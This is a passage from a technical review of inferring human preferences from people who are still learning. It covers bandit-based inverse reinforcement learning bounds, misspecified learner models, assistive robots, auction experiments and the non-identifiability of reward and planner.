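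If βₜ = ln t and w = 1, the chance of choosing B at choice t is 1/(t + 1). The person takes the worse route only about nine times in the first 10,000 choices, so their average regret goes to zero. The total information after T choices grows only like (ln T)³/3. If βₜ = t, the total never exceeds about 1.65, however long the record gets. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated weight under each schedule:

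| Choices observed | β = 1 | βₜ = ln t | βₜ = t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

For about the first 300 choices, the observer learns more from the person whose β rises like ln t than from the one whose β stays at 1. After that, the reverse is true. Going from 10,000 choices to a million roughly halves the uncertainty in the middle column, whereas a fixed β would cut it by a factor of ten.

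In the last column, the first five choices provide about 90 percent of the information that the person's choices will ever provide. Even the figure of 0.78 is optimistic, because there is about a 60 percent chance that this person never chooses B, and in that case only the prior puts an upper limit on the weight.

The total information also depends on the size of the weight, w. When βₜ = ln t, the chance of choosing B falls roughly as 1/tʷ, and the total information grows without limit if w is at most 1 but stays finite if w is larger. With a weight of 2, the person chooses B about once in their life on average, the total information stays below 1.9, and the standard deviation never falls below 0.73. So on this schedule, an observer with enough time could measure a mild preference to any precision, but not a strong one.

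### The limit set by how often a learner tries an option

A real learner often has to discover what the options are worth, which limits the observer in another way. In what Guo and colleagues call the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees a bandit learner choose among K options, but not the payoffs, and has to estimate each option's average payoff. Adding a constant to every payoff wouldn't change a typical learner's behaviour, so from the choices alone the observer can estimate only how far each option falls short of the best. The researchers therefore also tell the observer the best option's average payoff, though not which option it belongs to.

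Their lower bound applies to any learner and any method of estimation. Let E[nᵢ] be the number of times the learner is expected to choose a suboptimal option i. Suppose payoffs are either 0 or 1 and every average lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Then there is a second, very similar problem such that, in at least one of the two, the expected error in the estimate for option i is at least

(1/16) × min{ 1/√E[nᵢ], 1 }

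The proof has three steps:

1. Take the original problem and change only the average payoff of option i, by a small amount ε.
2. The learner can notice the change only by trying option i. The evidence that separates the two problems therefore grows in proportion to E[nᵢ]ε².
3. Choose ε to be about 1/√E[nᵢ], so that this evidence stays weak. Any observer will often confuse the two problems, and in one of them its error will be a sizeable fraction of ε.

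The same bound holds for an observer who sees the payoffs. The learner's choices reflect only what the learner has found out, so an observer watching those choices can't know more about option i than the payoffs themselves revealed. (The person whose β rose like ln t is not subject to this limit, because they knew the true difference before they started.)

Efficient learners try a bad option only about log T times in T rounds. Petriconi and colleagues point out that the lower bound then falls as 1/√(log T). Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T and lowers the bound by only 29 percent.

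### Reading the moment when a learner drops an option

No observer can get close to this limit for every learner, even among learners that explore a lot. Guo and colleagues give the example of explore-then-commit, a learner that chooses at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds and then sticks with whichever option has given the best rewards so far. In a million rounds, that might mean 10,000 random choices followed by 990,000 identical ones. The learner's average regret goes to zero, but its random choices don't depend on the rewards, and the observer can learn only which option came out ahead from the final commitment. Exploration helps the observer only if how much the learner explores depends on what it finds.

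Many efficient learners try an option more often if it is nearly as good as the best. The number of tries is roughly log T divided by the square of the option's shortfall. An observer could try to estimate the shortfall from the count, but the constant in this relation differs between options. Guo and colleagues show that the error of this estimate does not shrink with more rounds. A better estimate uses the details of the learner's rule.

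They develop estimators for two families of rules, both based on a confidence width that shrinks as the learner tries an option more often. In the standard version, the width after n tries is

C(n) = √(2 ln T / n)

Successive elimination tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average payoff falls at least 2C below the highest average. The difference is slightly less than 2C just before the drop and at least 2C just after, so the observer estimates the option's shortfall as the value of 2C when the learner last chose it. In a record of 10,000 rounds with two options, a learner who drops one after trying it 295 times must have found it worse by about 0.50. If the drop comes after 1,179 tries, the shortfall is about 0.25.

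The upper-confidence-bound rule has no such clear moment. It always chooses the option with the highest sum of average payoff and confidence width, and the width is larger for options the learner has rarely tried. When the learner picks option i and soon afterwards returns to the best option, the two sums must be nearly equal, so the difference in average payoffs is close to the difference in widths. If the learner has tried option i 60 times and the best option 5,000 times, the widths are 0.55 and 0.06, and the estimated shortfall in option i's average payoff is 0.49.

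For both families, the expected error is at most a constant times

√( log(E[nᵢ]√K) / E[nᵢ] )

which matches the lower bound apart from the logarithm. The observer has to know which rule the learner uses. If it doesn't know the constant in the confidence widths, it can still recover the shortfalls up to a common factor and conclude, for example, that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

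With two options, the observer's squared error is roughly the worse option's shortfall in average payoff divided by the learner's total regret. In simulations with average payoffs of 1 and 0.5, doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. A demonstrator who wants to be understood therefore has a reason to keep trying the worse option for longer than is good for them. In a test with four options, the observer's estimates were least accurate for the worst options because the learner gave up on them soonest.

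Guo and colleagues also applied the method to searches for good battery-charging protocols, using both laboratory data and physical simulation. The search program was the learner, each protocol was an option, and battery lifetime was the payoff. With 20 protocols, the lifetime estimates improved as the search went on. One protocol performed about equally well in two temperature ranges, but its lifetime was easier to estimate in the range where the other protocols performed similarly, because the learner had to try it more often there to tell it apart from the best. In a similar test with 100 to 400 genes, the error depended very little on the number of genes.

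### Shared features

These results treat every option separately, so learning about one doesn't help the learner with another. Preference weights connect the options, and *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can help. In the paper's problem, an option's average payoff is a weighted sum of d features. The learner works in phases with shrinking tolerances, and at the end of each phase it drops every option that seems to fall short of the best by more than twice that phase's tolerance.

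The observer looks at options dropped in the last phase. They must all be worse than the best by a small and roughly known amount. The observer selects d of them whose features differ in different directions, which gives d approximate equations for the d weights, and solves these by least squares. The error shrinks in proportion to

T^(−(ω − 1)/(2ω))

The parameter ω is larger when options almost as good as the best can still have quite different features. When ω is 2, the error falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many choices. As ω grows, the rate approaches 1/√T, the fastest that the lower bound of order √(d/T) allows.

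This is much faster than 1/√(log T), even though the learner still has low regret. The learner can keep trying options close to the best with little added regret, and what the observer learns about the weights from them also applies to options the learner dropped long ago. However, the method needs a rich set of options near the best one, and the observer must know the best option, its payoff, and which options the learner is still considering in each phase.

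### When beliefs can be recovered reliably

Petriconi and colleagues' method, which recovers the learner's beliefs instead of the true payoffs, also depends on exploration. The observer has to estimate the learner's choice probabilities, and the effect of an error in those estimates depends on how decisive the learner has become.

If v, the S-shaped curve that turns beliefs into probabilities, is the cumulative normal curve, an error of 0.001 in the probability of choosing an option has a larger effect when that probability is small. The error shifts the recovered value by 0.0025 times the learner's uncertainty about that option when the true probability is 0.5, by 0.006 times when it is 0.1, and by 0.04 times when it is 0.01. The shift grows without limit as the true probability approaches zero.

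The observer therefore sets a threshold γ and uses a choice only if the learner picked something other than their eventual favourite and both options had a probability of at least γ. If no estimated probability is off by more than η, the error in a believed difference is at most

(σₐ + σ_f) × c × η

where σₐ and σ_f are the learner's uncertainties about the chosen option and the favourite, and c is the steepest slope of the inverse curve over the probabilities that could arise. Raising γ makes c smaller and the inversion more stable, but leaves fewer choices to use. Petriconi and colleagues call the share of usable choices the coverage. For a no-regret learner it goes to zero, and the observer can do nothing about it, because for a given threshold the coverage depends only on the learner's behaviour.

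In the running example, by contrast, the person's probability of choosing B never falls below 0.27. With γ at 0.25, every B choice remains usable, and coverage levels off at about 27 percent.

Petriconi and colleagues measure overall error as the average error on usable choices multiplied by the coverage, so it can become small just because hardly any usable choices remain. In their simulations with eight options and a γ of 0.4, few choices qualified, and they warn against reading the small overall error there as a sign of better inversion. The theorem that this measure goes to zero for no-regret learners therefore does not imply that the observer ends up knowing the learner's beliefs precisely.

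Their main simulations used four options with average payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and ran each setting 100 times. When the learner kept the same policy for a whole batch of choices, larger batches gave better estimates but fewer updates. For 20,000 choices and 95 percent confidence, their formula limits the error in the probabilities to 0.09 with batches of 500 and 0.04 with batches of 2,000. The guarantee requires the threshold γ to be more than twice this error, so γ must be above about 0.19 with batches of 500 and 0.09 with batches of 2,000. But with batches of 2,000, the learner uses only ten different policies in the whole record.

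The researchers also tested a more realistic observer, which estimates the current probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices while the learner updates after every choice. This method has no guarantee. Its estimates generally became more accurate as the learner settled, but by then usable choices were becoming rare.

They also gave the observer wrong assumptions. In one test, its estimate of the learner's initial uncertainty about one option was off by a factor of up to four. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally faded as the learner gathered evidence. This is a problem because most of the usable choices also come early. In another test, the observer had the exact probabilities but applied the formula to learners that followed somewhat different rules. The errors were smallest for Thompson sampling, whose choice probabilities are close to those in the formula.

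### How informative a learner is compared with a settled person

Giles and Chan measured directly how much an observer learns from each kind of demonstrator. They used mutual information, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the reward:

M = H(w) − H(w | trajectories)

H is the entropy of the observer's distribution over candidate rewards. With two equally likely candidates, H is one bit, and an M of 1 would mean that the demonstrations always determine which candidate is correct.

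In the example with apples and bananas, with the same rewards and β as before, two trajectories give the following amounts of information.

| Probability of a switch ε | Settled person | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.29 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

The learner's figure stays the same because their reaction to the fruit they got doesn't depend on ε. The settled person is more informative until the fruits are switched about a third of the time.

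Giles and Chan then ran three sets of simulations. In each, the observer knew β, the learning rule and the list of candidate rewards.

The first was the environment with shaped rewards mentioned earlier, with four states, three actions and four candidate rewards. Over ten runs of 500 trajectories, the observer learned nothing from the settled demonstrator. With a learner who used direct evaluation and a β of 5, the posterior probability of the true reward rose to 1. This environment was designed to prevent inference from settled behaviour, so the result shows that a learner can reveal more, but not that this is common.

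The second was a 5×5 grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate pairs of values. The demonstrator slipped sideways with probability ε. Giles and Chan ran the experiment 150 times and averaged over ε values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A Q-learner could be more informative than a settled demonstrator when β was 2, but the settled demonstrator was more informative when β was 10.

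More slipping made the settled demonstrator less informative, as in the fruit example, but made the Q-learner more informative. Giles and Chan suspect this is partly because slipping slows learning, so the policy keeps changing for longer. Learners who used direct evaluation were most informative near the beginning. When someone has had only a few experiences, the observer can more easily tell which one changed their behaviour.

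The third set consisted of 200 runs of 200 trajectories each, in randomly generated environments with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate rewards. A single trajectory from a Q-learner contained less information than one from a settled demonstrator, but the learner's trajectories together contained more. In most cases, the learner's total exceeded the demonstrator's within 30 trajectories.

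This can happen because the information in separate trajectories overlaps. Each trajectory from a settled demonstrator shows what the best behaviour looks like, so once the observer knows that, further trajectories add little. A learner responds to a different set of experiences each time, so each additional trajectory is more likely to reveal something new. In the same environments, a higher β usually gave more information per trajectory but less in total, because a very consistent demonstrator reveals little about the rewards along paths they never take.

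### Which part of the record to watch

On the grid, a high β favoured the settled demonstrator, but with two routes it makes a settled person nearly useless to the observer, because they almost never choose B. The likely explanation is that the person with two routes faces the same easy decision every morning, while a demonstrator on the grid starts from many different squares. From some of those squares, two moves will be almost equally good, so even a very consistent person's choices there depend on small differences in reward.

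When a person repeats a decision with a clearly better option, the choices they make while learning can therefore be much more informative about the weight than the ones they make afterward. But this depends on how much the observer knows about the learning. The table gives the total information about the weight in 20 choices between the two routes, with a true weight of 1 and a true learning rate of 0.1. In the last column, the observer has to infer the learning rate from the same choices.

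| β | Settled person | Learner, rate known | Learner, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 1.67 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 6.04 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.49 | 0.08 |

With a β of 10 and a known learning rate, the learner's first 20 choices give the observer about as much information about the preference weight as 550 choices by someone who has finished learning. As the learner moves from indifference to near-certainty, there is a period when either route is still reasonably likely, and the speed of that change depends on the weight. It also depends on the learning rate, and early choices can hardly separate the two effects. If the observer doesn't know the rate, nearly all of the advantage disappears.

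An observer with no good model of the learning should therefore prefer the settled phase, provided that the person remains somewhat inconsistent or faces varied decisions. If the person ends up always making the same choice, such an observer can't infer the size of the weight from either phase and would do better to change the situation, for example by adding a toll to route A.

The learning phase is also more informative than later behavior when several rewards lead to the same settled policy, or when actions have little effect on what happens. In both cases, an observer who can see the person's experiences can learn from how the person reacts to them. These reactions disappear once the person has finished learning.

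An observer who only needs to make good decisions can discard the learning phase. *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* (2026) drops an initial burn-in period and imitates what the learner does afterwards. With a burn-in of suitable length, the loss from the resulting decisions falls at about 1/√N for N observations, even though the observer never sees a reward. A settled policy may reveal nothing about how much worse the rejected options are, but the observer doesn't need that information to make good decisions.

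## Whether people learn as the models assume, and what a wrong model costs

An observer can imitate a settled policy without a model of how the person learns, but needs one to infer weights from the learning phase, and that model may be wrong. Giles and Chan measured how much a wrong model worsens inference on their 5×5 grid, where each of the 25 candidate rewards starts with a probability of 4 percent. They ran 150 simulations of 181 trajectories for each kind of mistake, always with the correct β.

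When the observer modelled a Q-learner as a settled person, one who is no longer learning, the true reward ended with an average posterior probability of just over 4 percent. The opposite mistake was about as bad. In both cases, the earliest trajectories misled the observer most, because the mismatch shrinks over time. A learner gradually comes to behave like a settled person, and a model that wrongly assumes learning predicts increasingly competent behaviour, which fits a person who was competent from the start. Giles and Chan see this as a justification for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

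Assuming the wrong learning rule usually gave better results than ignoring learning. Giles and Chan varied λ, which moves a TD(λ) learner between Q-learning (λ = 0) and direct evaluation (λ = 1). When the true λ was 0.5, the true reward got a posterior probability of at least 20 percent for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. The results were as poor as those from ignoring learning only when the assumed and true λ were far apart. However, a posterior probability of 20 percent still leaves most of the probability on wrong rewards, and all of these learners came from one family of rules.

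### How a posterior can be narrow and wrong

An average of 4 percent could come from an observer who stayed undecided, or from one who finished every run certain of one candidate and was right once in 25 runs.

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. If none of them is right, the probability moves to whichever predicts the choices best. Suppose two candidates are both wrong, but the first gives each choice a log-probability that is 0.01 higher on average. After 1,000 choices, the odds of the first over the second will have grown by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

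For example, suppose the person choosing between routes A and B has finished learning, and that β and the true weight are both 1. The person also has a habit, so that whichever route they took yesterday is worth 1 more to them today. They choose A with probability 0.88 after a day on A and 0.50 after a day on B, which works out at 81 percent of days in the long run. An observer whose model leaves out habits infers a weight of 1.43:

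| Choices observed | Estimated weight | Stated standard deviation | Distance from truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.08 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.43 | 0.03 | 17 |

The stated standard deviation shrinks as the number of choices grows because its formula assumes the model is correct. Unlike the slow learner's error in the first view, this error never goes away.

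The observer could still discover the problem by checking the model's predictions against the person's choices. In 1,000 choices, about 190 follow a day on B. The model predicts that the person will take A on about 155 of those days, but they take it on only about 96. The posterior doesn't show this mismatch, so the observer has to think to check for it.

### Helping someone who is still learning

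A wrong model can do more damage when the observer also acts, because its actions affect what the person learns next. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose among options with unknown payoffs. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot delivers that option or a different one. The person then sees the payoff, but the robot sees only the requests.

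The simulations had four options, each paying 1 or 0 with a fixed probability, and lasted 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues trained one robot for each kind of simulated person. The settled person knew the payoff probabilities and asked for the best option, except for an occasional random request. The others were still learning.

For each learner, the table compares an observer with the correct model to one that assumed the person was no longer learning. The middle columns give the log-density of the true payoff probabilities after five requests, estimated by Metropolis-Hastings. The prior's log-density is 0, so a negative number means the observer would have done better to ignore the requests. The last two columns give the change in total reward when the robot helped.

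| Simulated learner | Log-density, correct model | Log-density, assumed settled | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, assumed settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, sometimes at random | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
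| Near-optimal learner | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that assumed a settled person made four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. (The near-optimal learner had almost nothing to gain from help, and Chan and colleagues blame the small loss under the correct model on imperfect training.)

The robot can stop the person from learning. Suppose the person knows the average payoff of one of two options but not the other, and always asks for whichever looks better so far. The robot delivers whichever option the person has requested most often. If the unknown option gives low payoffs at first, the person may start asking for the known one. Once the robot switches to the known option too, the person gets no more evidence about the unknown one and never changes their mind. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with positive probability even when the unknown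 option is better.

They also prove that a robot can avoid the trap by trying every option from time to time, at a rate that falls toward zero, and otherwise delivering the most requested one. This works if the person asks for the option with the best average to date more often than any other. The robot doesn't need to know the rest of the person's learning rule.

Assuming the wrong kind of learner helped in some cases and did harm in others. The robot trained for someone who picks the best option so far helped all four imperfect learners, so it might be a reasonable default. But the robot trained for a near-optimal learner harmed everyone except the person who favoured uncertain options. When the person used Thompson sampling, it did more harm than the robot that ignored learning (−1.53 against −0.19), so modelling some kind of learning is not always safer than modelling none.

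How well people learn on their own is also a poor guide to how easy they are to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss never stops making mistakes, but a robot with the right model can infer the last payoff exactly from each request. With that robot's help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. Across twelve simulated policies, assisted regret was lower when the first five requests carried more information about which option was best (correlation −0.82).

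### Bidders whose values were known

Simulated people learn by whatever rule the researchers choose. To test an inference method on real people, researchers need to know what those people were trying to get, and they usually don't. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, avoided this problem by assigning the participants' values themselves.

The data came from 120 participants who played advertisers in groups of five. Each participant received a random value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Every second for 25 minutes, the software auctioned five ad positions that drew clicks from 2 to 38 percent of users, and participants could change their bids at any time. Half of the groups played under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, where bidding one's true value is always best. The other half played under the generalized second-price (GSP)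 rule that search engines commonly use, where the best bid depends on what others do. Within each half, some groups knew their values from the start, and the others had to work them out from their earnings, much as the film viewer discovers a taste for thrillers.

The participants learned, as their regret fell over the session to around 15 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, but they changed their bids more and more often instead of settling on one. Even participants who knew their value and played under the VCG rule did this, although they only had to enter one number and leave it.

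Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as a learning phase. They then estimated each person's value as the one that would minimise their regret in coins. (Nekipelov and colleagues had instead minimised regret as a fraction of the profit from the best fixed bid.) For comparison, they applied standard methods that assume equilibrium:

| Auction rule | Method | Typical error in estimated value |
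|---|---|---|
| VCG | Minimum regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| GSP | Minimum regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best response to others' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% |

The error is the square root of the average squared percentage error, so large misses count heavily. Under the GSP rule, only the difference between minimum regret and the last method was statistically significant. The minimum-regret method therefore worked at least as well as the equilibrium method with weaker assumptions, but an error of about a quarter is large for an assistant that must make fine trade-offs.

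Results also differed sharply between participants, which the averages don't show. Those with the highest value lost less than 6 percent of what they could have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half. Under the VCG rule, the error in the estimated value was about 13 percent for the highest-value participants and about 40 percent for the lowest. The low-value participants bid too much, so the regret method overestimated their values. Under the GSP rule, its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137 percent of the true value.

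Nisan and Noti suggest that these participants found it frustrating to play well. Someone with a low value earns the most by accepting the worst positions, which feels like losing, so they keep trying to win. The experiment assigned values at random, so differences in education or ability can't explain the pattern.

The overbidding continued in the second half of the session, after regret had levelled off, which is a problem for the idea that the effect of early errors fades over time. Nekipelov and colleagues had taken high regret on Bing as a sign that bidding software was still learning. In the laboratory, high regret could also come from a person who had a low value and had stopped improving.

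Averaging the two VCG estimates cut the error to 21.7 percent. Dividing each estimate by the average bias for that person's usual position considerably reduced the error under the GSP rule, but Nisan and Noti calculated that bias from the true values, which an ordinary observer wouldn't have. They also got better results by using the regret at every possible value instead of only the minimum regret, an idea they developed into quantal regret.

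### Learning rate, β and the size of a reward

Even psychologists who set the rewards can struggle to separate a person's learning rate from the randomness in their choices. An observer inferring preferences also has to work out how much the person values each reward.

In the model that Zhu and colleagues fitted, a reward's effect on the log-odds of repeating an action starts at the learning rate η times a sensitivity, then fades by a fraction η with each further choice. Suppose a rewarding thriller adds 0.60 to the log-odds that someone will choose another, and after one more choice without a reward the effect has fallen to 0.42. That is a 30 percent drop, so η is 0.3 and the sensitivity is 0.60 divided by 0.3, or 2.

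That sensitivity is β multiplied by the value of the reward, and as with a settled person, an observer can't use the choices to separate the two. If one viewer reacts to thrillers twice as strongly as another, the observer therefore can't conclude that the first likes them twice as much.

Comparisons within one person are safer. If a viewer has a sensitivity of 2 to thrillers and 1 to comedies, and β is the same for both genres, then β cancels in the ratio and thrillers are worth twice as much to them. But Zhu and colleagues also fit models with a separate learning rate and sensitivity for each option. In those models, the ratio could reflect either a stronger preference for one option or a stronger reaction to its rewards.

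Another of their models adds a tendency to repeat the last choice whether or not it brought a reward. This would capture the habit in the example above, but it needs more parameters. In their hardest simulation, with ten options, the model had 40 parameters and the observer saw 200 choices. Their faster method estimated the parameters less accurately than other methods in this simulation, although it predicted the choices almost as well. Zhu and colleagues expect that several sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

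Many researchers can accept this trade-off between parameters, because they want the person's changing estimates of each option more than the parameters behind them. An observer who wants preference weights can't, because the weights are among the parameters affected. The study's real data also came from nine mice whose true parameters nobody knows, so researchers can use the data to test how well a model predicts choices, but not whether it has found the right parameters.

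### Robots that infer weights while working with people

A few experiments have run Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning live with human participants. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a person and a robot search 40 sites in a simulated town for armed attackers. At each site the robot recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle first, which takes about 15 seconds, or entering directly, which reduces health by 5 points if an attacker is there. The robot infers how the person weighs health against time, using two weights that sum to one.

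The robot's model of the person has a component that the models so far lack. With a probability equal to their current trust in the robot, the person simply follows the recommendation. Otherwise they choose by a Boltzmann policy. If trust is t, and the Boltzmann policy would choose the recommended action with probability q, then

P(person follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t)q

When trust is high, agreement is weak evidence of a person's preferences. Suppose trust t is 0.8 and the robot recommends the vehicle. If someone who cares about health would choose it unprompted with probability 0.9, and someone in a hurry with probability 0.1, they follow the recommendation with probabilities 0.98 and 0.82, which are too close to tell the two people apart. They refuse it with probabilities 0.02 and 0.18, so one refusal multiplies the odds that the person is in a hurry by nine.

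In this model, the person's trust in the robot rises or falls after each site, depending on whether the robot's recommendation turned out well by the person's own weights. The robot therefore models how the person learns about it, but it assumes that the person already understands the task. The display helped people understand the task by showing the chance of an attacker and the average search time with and without the vehicle.

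In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), each participant completed three missions, one with each of three robots. To minimise learning effects, the researchers varied the order in a Latin square, so that each robot came first, second and third equally often. This is a sensible way to compare robots, because practice helps all three equally, but it doesn't correct the weights inferred for any one person. If a newcomer overuses the vehicle until they learn how much danger there is, the robot will overestimate how much they care about health.

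One robot inferred the person's weights and adopted them, another inferred them but pursued its own, and a third assumed that the person shared its own. When the inference started from a uniform prior, the 24 participants trusted the adapting robot most, at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 and 0.42 for the others. They followed its advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. In a separate experiment that used a prior from earlier participants, 30 people trusted the three robots about equally. Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

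These results support adapting to people when no good prior is available. They don't test whether the inferred weights were right, because a robot can gain trust with any weights that predict what the person will do. Participants rated the importance of health and time before each mission, but the researchers used those ratings to score the team's performance. Comparing the ratings with the inferred weights, mission by mission, would help check for practice effects.

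In simulations, Bhat and colleagues found that trust can be low even when the person and the robot have the same weights. The simulated people judged advice by its outcome, while the robot maximised expected reward. When both were extremely cautious, the robot kept recommending the vehicle, and the advice looked like a waste of time at every site that turned out to be empty. An observer whose model left out trust could easily mistake refusals caused by low trust for impatience.

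### Learning or changing tastes

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay fixed. Other methods assume the opposite and attribute changes in behaviour to the reward.

*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that updates a belief about the weights from short windows of recent actions. It allows for gradual drift and sudden switches, and detects a switch when one belief differs sharply from the one before. In simulation, the method tracked changing weights and helped a robot work better with its teammate. But a newcomer who discovers a shortcut also changes behaviour suddenly, and the method would record this as a change in preferences.

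Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, show how much freedom a changing reward allows. With a Boltzmann-type policy and β set to 1, any sequence of policies fits the rewards

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ × (average of νₜ₊₁(s′) over the possible next states)

where ν can be any set of numbers, one for each state and time step, that is zero after the last step. This is reward shaping with a potential that can vary over time. With ten states and 20 steps, the observer has 200 numbers to choose freely.

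To pick one answer, Shehab and colleagues look for the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes. They start at the end of the record and extend a constant reward backwards as far as it will fit, then start a new one. They prove that this minimizes the number of changes. A second method selects rewards that use the fewest features. Both assume less than earlier approaches, which required the reward to follow a set pattern, such as a random walk, or the observer to know the number of different rewards in advance.

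Even with the fewest possible switches, the method would conclude that the learner in the running example changed preference before every choice, though the weight was 1 throughout. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, so ν cancels when the observer compares the two routes. The difference in reward must then equal the log-odds of choosing A, which rise from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19 and so on.

Economists can test whether any fixed preferences could explain a record of purchases. As Krishnamurthy explains, a theorem by Afriat implies that the purchases fit some fixed utility function exactly when they contain no inconsistent cycles. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1 on Monday, and someone buys three coffees. On Friday the prices are reversed, and they buy three teas. Each time they spent $6 although the other bundle cost $3, so they preferred the coffees on Monday and the teas on Friday.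 No fixed utility function in which more is always better fits both days. The test detects this inconsistency but not its cause, which could be that the person discovered they like tea or grew tired of coffee.

Suppose someone takes routes A and B equally often for 50 days and then starts taking A, which uses one unit less fuel, on 73 percent of days. Perhaps they always cared about fuel and found out about A's advantage on day 50, or perhaps they always knew about it and only began to care then. More choices between A and B would not settle which explanation is right, but a different kind of choice might. If A had been closed on some of the early days, the person would have had to choose between B and a third route, C, which they knew saved the same amount of fuel as A. How often they chose C would be evidence of whether they already cared about fuel.

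| Explanation | A over B, before day 50 | A over B, after day 50 | C over B, before day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned that A saves fuel | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Began to care about fuel | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The choices between A and B are equally probable under both explanations, so they don't change the observer's prior. Thirty early choices between C and B would typically favour the correct explanation by around 30 to 1. However, the observer has to know that the person knew about C, because someone who didn't would have chosen C only half the time even if they had always cared about fuel. Asking people what they believe, or giving them the facts at the start, would distinguish learning from changing tastes better than a longer record of choices would.

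### Separating values from planning

In the fuel example, the observer assumed that the person tends to choose what they believe is better. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), argue that behaviour can't justify even this assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. Many such pairs produce the same policy.

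Take a settled person who chooses A with probability 0.73. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Weight on A's feature | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 | Boltzmann policy with β = 1 |
| −1 | Boltzmann policy with β = −1, which favours worse options |
| 0 | Chooses A with probability 0.73 whatever the reward |

An assistant that accepted the first pair would steer the person toward A, and one that accepted the second would steer them toward B. Reward shaping is a milder problem because, as Cao and colleagues showed, an observer can resolve it by watching the person in sufficiently different environments. That method can't rule out the reversed pair in the second row, because it matches the first pair in every environment.

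Watching the person learn doesn't reveal the signs of the rewards and β either. In Giles and Chan's models, the value estimates start at zero and every later estimate is a weighted sum of rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward therefore reverses the sign of every estimate. If the sign of β is reversed too, the choice probabilities stay the same from the first choice to the last.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a preference for simplicity isn't enough, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The argument goes roughly like this:

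1. Take the simplest pair that produces the person's policy. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a description of the policy need be only slightly longer than a description of the pair.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a few more lines to write a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.
3. This empty explanation is therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. The same is true of a reversed pair, which adds only two minus signs.

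Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

Two explanations of a person's behaviour can make identical predictions and still call for opposite actions from an assistant, because preferences also guide what the assistant does for the person. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, accepts that the difference between two such explanations doesn't matter in physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either.

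Another reply is that the necessary assumptions are mild. Few people would object to assuming that β is positive, and every method covered here assumes something similar. The gradient methods assume that people move toward what they want, and the regret methods assume that people do nearly as well as they could. Any of these assumptions rules out the reversed pair, but they help less with ordinary human failings. If someone keeps smoking while saying that they want to quit, assuming a positive β doesn't settle whether the smoking or the statement is better evidence of what they value.

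Researchers can also study planning separately, by giving people tasks with known rewards and measuring their mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues did this when they fitted β before inferring an unknown reward. The approach works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing other rewards. They didn't in the auction experiment, where participants with low values overbid and those with high values mostly didn't. A model of planning fitted to the high-value bidders would have given the wrong values for the others.

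Even the known values in that experiment rest on the assumption that participants cared only about coins. Nisan and Noti could call the overbidding a mistake because they had set what each click was worth in coins. But some of the low-value participants may have enjoyed winning a good position and been willing to pay for it. If so, some of their overbidding reflected a preference that the experiment had left out.
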